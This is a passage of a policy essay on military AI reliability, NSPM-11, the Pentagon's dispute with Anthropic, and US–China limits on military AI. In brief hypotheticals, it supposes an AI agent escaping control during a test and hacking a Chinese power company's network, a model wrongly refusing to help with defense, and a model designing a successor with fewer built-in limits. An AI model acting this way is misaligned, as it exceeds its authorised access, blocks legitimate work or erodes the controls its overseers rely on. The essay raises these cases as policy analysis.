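Most test results are secret, and the public ones are mixed. AI has done well at some narrow tasks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 percent of the time when software guided the final approach. Enemy jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot, but the software doesn't need that link. The figures are rough and cover one task, in which a person has usually already picked the target.

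In 2023, the US Air Force and the Pentagon's advanced research agency had AI fly a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human pilot. Safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of the aircraft's critical software over 21 test flights. The program was fast because it tested constantly, which suggests that speed and reliability conflict less when testers work alongside developers.

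Military AI has been less accurate when conditions changed. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force experiment with software that looked for missiles. It worked well on images taken from the side but was right only about a quarter of the time on images from nearly overhead. The software estimated its own accuracy at 90 percent, so an operator who relied on that estimate would have trusted it when it was usually wrong. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, which fell to under 30 percent in snow. Newer versions have probably improved, but the Pentagon has not published comparable figures for them.

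People can also fool a system on purpose. Paul Scharre has described a test in which engineers spent days training a robot to recognize people walking, and then eight US Marines tried to reach its camera without being noticed. All eight succeeded. Two hid under a cardboard box, and others somersaulted across the field.

Older automated weapons, including defensive ones, have killed friendly troops. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust its software.

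NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran, reportedly because outdated data labeled it a military site. NOTUS doesn't establish that AI chose the target, and people working from the same data could have made the same mistake. But speed makes such errors harder to catch. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so ten teams sharing the checking would have had about 14 minutes per target, unless planners had checked the targets before the war. Even if 99 percent of the thousand targets had been correct, ten would have been wrong.

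### What NSPM-11 requires

Five months after Hegseth's strategy, President Trump gave reliability more weight in NSPM-11. The White House gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI and a joint strategy for managing its risks. That deadline was almost nine months after Hegseth set the 30-day target for new models. Agencies must also prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, if Congress funds it.

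The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting, analyzing and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but the term doesn't appear again in the published text. The classified annex may assign this work to someone. If it doesn't, one unit could discover a fault and have no standard way to warn the others.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule has a good defensive purpose, since a supplier might withdraw a model in the middle of a war, or a rival might break into the supplier's network and sabotage the model. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects requirements like this one to end up in government contracts.

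The same rule could make repairs slower, because a company that found a dangerous flaw would need permission to make any material change. Companies may not learn of flaws if they can't see how the military uses their models. In the government version of Anthropic's Claude, for example, a safeguard scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

On paper, NSPM-11 should prevail where it conflicts with Hegseth's strategy, because Trump ordered agencies to align their policies with it. But he also told them to make the best models available "without delay", so an official who wanted to keep the 30-day target could also cite NSPM-11.

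### The rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes its definition of these weapons as ones that, "once activated, can select and engage" targets without further human action. American policy does not prohibit them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but the directive requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some defensive weapons from that review, such as human-supervised systems that shoot down missiles attacking a crewed base or ship.

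A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This overstates what the directive requires, since a weapon could comply even if it chose its own targets after a person switched it on. The directive's wording is about as loose as that of Trump and Xi's November understanding, reported by Reuters, that military AI decisions should involve humans.

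In NSPM-11, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. It is also unclear whether officials finished the broader policy on governing AI in national security systems, which was also due September 3. Until they publish both, nobody outside the government can tell whether the safeguards are now weaker or stronger.

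Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in June that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. His most original point is that an allied country might close its bases or airspace to American forces if an American weapon killed civilians there. Fielding a weapon hastily could therefore reduce American power as well as safety, because a rival could have good reason to trick it into such an accident, and might gain more from the lost base than from destroying the weapon.

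Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, worries less about an update. He told NOTUS that the existing version can accommodate new technology and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't kill their own troops. But an office that Hegseth ranks on speed also has an interest in fielding weapons quickly, and it won't be using them itself.

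Another problem is that the directive covers weapons but not most of the software that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software and sensors that find targets and direct strikes as a weapon system in their own right. That would bring systems like Maven under closer review, which makes sense given how many strikes Maven can speed up. But senior officials would be overwhelmed if they had to approve every update to every program that contributes to targeting.

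Congress may settle some of this. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved limits on military AI. According to NOTUS, the bill would put some of Directive 3000.09's testing rules into law, forbid the military to let AI decide on using a nuclear weapon, and require reports to Congress on accidents with autonomous weapons. Putting the testing rules into law would keep the Barrier Removal Board from waiving them, because it can waive only requirements that are not in law. Read literally, the board's powers could extend to the directive now, since it is only Pentagon policy.

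The Pentagon is organizing to field far more of these weapons. It plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is meant to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone costs. Hegseth named the project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army with the longbow. He called the longbow a new technology, but English archers had already won with it at Crécy in 1346, so Agincourt is a better example of what a thoroughly tested weapon can do.

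### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who decides when a model is reliable enough for lethal use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

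In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January strategy then required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, which is more an argument about rights than reliability.

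At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

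The Pentagon's best argument also concerns reliability. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will be available. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. Anthropic answered that it knew how its model behaved and was describing the model's limits, not second-guessing military operations. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

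Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of the designations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war outweighed the financial harm to one company.

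The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had no sound basis for calling it a risk. The government had first relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude after delivery. It later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Its remaining basis was that officials did not trust the company. But Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers.

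A month later, the Washington appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The judges in the majority considered it Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still unresolved in November.

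The government's behavior makes the security argument harder to believe. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes little sense if Claude was dangerous to use. Soon after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating and told Anthropic "we are very close here". By August, officials were discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos, which the NSA had never stopped using.

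The case also shows that Hegseth was willing to disrupt the rapid fielding of AI to avoid a supplier's limits on how the military could use its product. He excluded one of the two leading American developers from a force that was supposed to have the latest models within 30 days. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which had reportedly helped plan strikes on Iran. Giving up Claude may have been a reasonable choice, because the Pentagon had other suppliers and could have let the contract end. But the designation went further by punishing a supplier that had said its product was not ready for a particular use.

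The trade group CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but the concern is serious for military reliability. NSPM-11 asks agencies to buy AI that works outside the conditions its designers intended, and the designers usually know first where it fails. If designers expect to lose government business for warning of those failures in a contract, the Pentagon may have to find them itself.

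## Agreements and restraint between rivals

The Pentagon can choose how carefully it tests its own weapons, but not how carefully China does. If a Chinese drone mistook an American patrol for an attack, the two countries could end up in a war neither wanted. Rival governments therefore sometimes agree to limits.

### When a competitor accepts limits

Rivals agree most easily when an accident would hurt both sides. In 1972, after years of collisions and near misses, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which barred their navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships. Neither side had to give up any ships, and each captain could see whether the other was complying. Preventing accidents is an absolute aim, because making Soviet crews safer does not make American crews less safe.

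Rivals may also accept limits if neither expects to keep a lead. The two superpowers restricted missile defenses that same year partly because each could add warheads more cheaply than the other could add interceptors, so a race would have been expensive without protecting either side. Leads in AI models seem similarly hard to keep, since recent ones have lasted only months. But a government will accept limits for this reason only if it believes its lead is temporary, and NSPM-11 promises an "enduring" one.

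If cheating would pay, a state needs some way to check that its rival is complying. In the version of the two-state game where racing alone is worth 5, both states race, even though mutual restraint would give each of them 4. Now suppose they promise to hold back, and let *q* be the chance that a state discovers its rival's cheating in time to join the race. Both then get 2, so cheating is worth

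5(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 5 − 3*q*

This is less than 4 if *q* is more than one third, so even mediocre inspections could sustain the agreement. Inspections have to be better when a government expects more from winning. If racing alone is worth 10, because the winner could dominate everyone else, *q* has to exceed three quarters.

Inspectors also have to be quick. Suppose the United States leads by three months and both countries agree to work at half their normal pace. If China secretly continues at full speed, it gains half a month every month and catches up after six. If inspectors catch it after four months, the United States is still one month ahead. If the United States cheats instead, its lead grows to five months in the same period. The country that is behind has less room for error, so it has good reason to insist on strict inspections.

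Inspections can also weaken the country that allows them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states often reject agreements because the access needed to prove compliance would also help a rival plan an attack. An inspector in an American data center might learn how to train a better model or how to sabotage the building.

Even with perfect inspections, the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as equal. A freeze on AI computing power would preserve America's roughly fivefold advantage, while a common ceiling would eliminate it. Nuclear talks have the same difficulty. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said in November that China would stop adding weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing".

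### What past agreements achieved

| Agreement | How each side could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Crews watched each other's ships | Fewer dangerous encounters; it outlasted the Cold War |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons program |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors visited bases and factories | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
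| US–China pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Security companies and spy agencies tracked intrusions | Hacking fell for a time, then revived |

The clearest failure is the ban on biological weapons, which the White House's August 2026 strategy cites as an example of mutual restraint. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then expanded its program, employing tens of thousands of people under cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

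Still, the United States probably lost little by signing. President Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, having decided that the country didn't need such weapons. A state may reasonably accept a limit that nobody can verify if it would keep to that limit anyway, but it would be unwise to give up something it needs for such a limit.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked better because inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. The treaty still collapsed after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. Inspections gave each side evidence about the other's behavior but could not make Russia want to comply.

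For inspectors, AI resembles biological weapons more than missiles, because the same laboratory can do harmless or dangerous work. Inspectors who count a data center's chips still don't learn what the chips are used for, and they couldn't count the copies of a finished model.

The closest precedent for the present talks is the 2015 pledge by Xi Jinping and President Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye found far fewer Chinese intrusions by 2016, but the decline had begun about a year before the pledge. Other causes, such as American indictments and Xi's military reforms, may explain much of it. By 2018, a senior NSA official said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds.

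### The American and Chinese record on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported it. The statement does not cover the information used to make that decision, so it would still be satisfied if a president ordered a launch because warning software had falsely detected incoming missiles.

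The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden. The United States and China agreed to restart talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former officials told Chow that the talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses in AI. This is a sensible reason for Americans to attend, but it also encourages Chinese officials to say little.

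When Xi visited Washington in September, he called for keeping AI under human control. Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted as continued opposition to guardrails. The summit still produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

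*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments confirming the dialogue and the channel in almost identical words. The statements differed mainly in their name for the technology. The White House wrote that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the English version of China's statement still used "AI". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how one side can announce an agreement that the other doesn't repeat.

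There is a more important discrepancy between the U.S. and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's official news agency, Xinhua, reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions. Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

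| Meeting | What both governments reported | What only the American side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of importance |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, an incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications | An agreement to say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | General support for controlling AI's risks | Human involvement in military decisions; no autonomous major military action |

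Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since China's white paper says weapons should stay under human control. But China can more easily deny or reinterpret a promise it has not published. By November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue's exchange planned for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

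### What the incident channel could do

Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent broke into a Chinese power company's network. A prompt warning could keep Beijing from treating the accident as an attack and help the power company repair the damage. But a warning would also reveal a weakness in American safeguards, and a government that had attacked on purpose could send a similar warning to claim it was an accident.

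Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House has not defined an "incident". Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. Without a clear definition, governments can use the channel for dangers they didn't foresee, but they can also stay silent when reporting would be embarrassing.

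Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline opened in 1963 and carried typed messages because its designers worried that leaders might misunderstand each other on the telephone. It proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when the Americans used it to explain their fleet's movements.

China has a record of not answering American calls during crises. After an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, Chinese officials left the US ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In 2023, China's defense minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officials have tended to treat communication as a reward for good relations, while American officials want it most when relations are bad. The new channel will help only if both sides staff it and use it during a dispute.

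Disputes over other issues can also end a dialogue, and the AI dialogue between the United States and China could end this way. The two countries held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Whether limits are separate from competition

Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead. That week, the Commerce Department was also restricting Chinese access to rented chips. Rivals can limit one kind of danger while still competing over everything else, as the superpowers did for decades.

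The United States and China both have reason to honor an agreement to keep nuclear launches under human control, even without inspections, because no sane leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war. If Chinese leaders keep control of their own missiles, the United States can deter them just as well as before, and Americans are safer from a fault in Chinese software.

The claim that limits have little to do with competition holds only when they rule out little that would help win a war, so it is much weaker for ordinary battles. Suppose two drone swarms meet, and one side needs ten seconds for a person to approve each target. At 150 kilometers an hour, an enemy drone covers more than 400 meters in that time. A rule requiring approval could decide who wins, particularly if the other side ignored it.

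Bessent's descriptions of the understanding differ on how much it requires. He first referred to "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include a drone's choice of target. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who ordered a thousand autonomous drones into battle would satisfy the second version but not the first. The first might also conflict with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which permits such drones.

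Neither version would be easy to verify. A log can record that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer had time to think, and China would have little reason to trust an American log. An army could also require human approval in every exercise, then remove the requirement with a software update on the first day of a war.

Vague understandings can still be useful. An officer who objects to an autonomous system can cite the president's promise, and negotiators can turn a general statement into narrower rules. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Better testing would reduce accidents in both countries, though some tests would also reveal what a model could do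 in an attack.

More ambitious limits look unlikely for now. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes joint action very difficult. That same month, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

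### How a leading state could show restraint

Summits have dealt more with accidents than with the fear of domination. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how the United States, if it were about to gain a decisive advantage, could convince China that it would not use AI to destroy China's independence.

Promises alone are weak evidence of restraint, because a government planning to dominate would make them too. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from using its advantage to subjugate China and lose 20 in reputation from breaking its word. It would break its word, since only a penalty above 100 would stop it, and Chinese leaders can work that out.

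The United States also can't prove it is peaceful by making a sacrifice in advance. An aggressive government might give up something worth 90 to look peaceful, avoid a Chinese attack, and later gain 100 from its advantage. A peaceful government expects no such gain, so it would be willing to give up less. The United States has to change what it would gain, or be able to do, once it has the advantage.

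AI makes agreements between rivals harder to sustain. A country made rich by AI might not care about a penalty that looks enormous today, and the leaders who make a promise may leave office or change their minds once domination is possible. The proposals in the table differ mainly in how far they deal with these problems.

| Proposal | What a rival could verify | Cost in defensive capability |
|---|---|---|
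| Diplomatic assurances | That officials gave them, but not that they meant them | Almost none |
| Rules on sovereignty built into AI models | The published rules, but not the version the military runs | Low, unless the model wrongly refuses to help with defense |
| Chips that prevent dangerous abilities | Possibly a great deal, if inspectors could find every data center | High, because the same abilities help design defenses |
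| More power for Congress over first strikes | The law, but not every covert operation | Low, if retaliation needs no vote |
| AI chips held in another country | How many chips are there | High in a war, if the host cut off access |
| Weapons that fire only after an attack | Little, without access to the weapons and their software | High, if an enemy could fool them |

Diplomacy is the least demanding way for the United States to reassure China. Regular meetings over several years and under different presidents let China see what American officials care about. They also help the United States find out whether China believes its assurances, before a misunderstanding leads to an attack. Patell and Guest don't expect meetings to be enough, but officials would need a forum like this to negotiate more demanding commitments.

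Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. China could read the document but could not easily tell whether the Pentagon was using a different version, since anyone with a model's weights can undo such training with little effort. A model might also help design a successor that has less respect for sovereignty. The American government has recently moved in the opposite direction, insisting on "all lawful uses" and punishing Anthropic for refusing.

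A stronger guarantee would use chips that physically prevent an AI system from gaining certain abilities. Such chips may take several more years to develop. China would also need to know that the United States had no secret data centers with ordinary chips, which might require tracking computing power across the country. The restrictions could severely weaken defense, because a system that can't invent weapons may also be unable to find ways of stopping them. General scientific ability could also still lead to a dangerous invention.

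Institutional checks would probably be less burdensome. Congress could require its own approval for a first strike, while leaving the president free to respond to one. China could read the law but might doubt that it would restrain a president, since presidents have bombed Libya, Syria and Iran without asking Congress first. The law would also need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it would not have applied to an AI-run cyberattack that was over in an hour.

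Patell and Guest also suggest more oversight of the Pentagon's most secret programs. The defense secretary can limit some information to a handful of members of Congress and their staff. Ending that power for weapons developed with AI would make secret preparations harder, though China still couldn't see the programs. Announcing the change might even alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

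Some of the proposals are deliberately speculative. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. It could also build weapons that unlock only when they detect an attack, but an enemy might fool the detection system and keep them locked. A missile that disables itself outside a set area is simpler because it only has to track its own location. That design would suit an interceptor over Alaska, but not a missile meant for retaliation.

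These locks have partial precedents. The devices that prevent unauthorized use of American nuclear weapons stop a rogue officer but not the president, whom China would worry about. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included an automatic penalty, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025. But the United States had left the agreement seven years earlier, so the penalty failed to keep both sides in it.

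None of these measures would reassure a government that was certain the United States intended to subjugate it, but most governments will be less certain, and even modest reassurance can matter to them. In the earlier example, frightened Chinese leaders thought missile strikes on American data centers were worthwhile because the strikes would prevent 25 units of expected harm to China while causing 20. They reached this conclusion partly because they saw a 70 percent chance that the United States would abuse its advantage. If laws and diplomacy lowered their estimate to 40 percent, the strikes would prevent only about 14 units of harm, and China would do better to wait.

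Some Americans would call this an unnecessary concession. Patell and Guest reply that it is meant to protect the United States from a war, and that the capability it would give up is one for destroying other countries' independence. This answer works well for measures such as the law on first strikes, but it is less convincing for locks that could fail when the United States needed to defend itself.

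If the United States limited itself, it would want China to do the same, but China has fewer ways to show restraint. It has no independent legislature that could stop Xi from ordering an attack, and few outsiders would believe that a Chinese law could stop him. China would have to rely more on inspections and on limits built into its hardware. These measures take the longest to develop and reveal the most to a rival.
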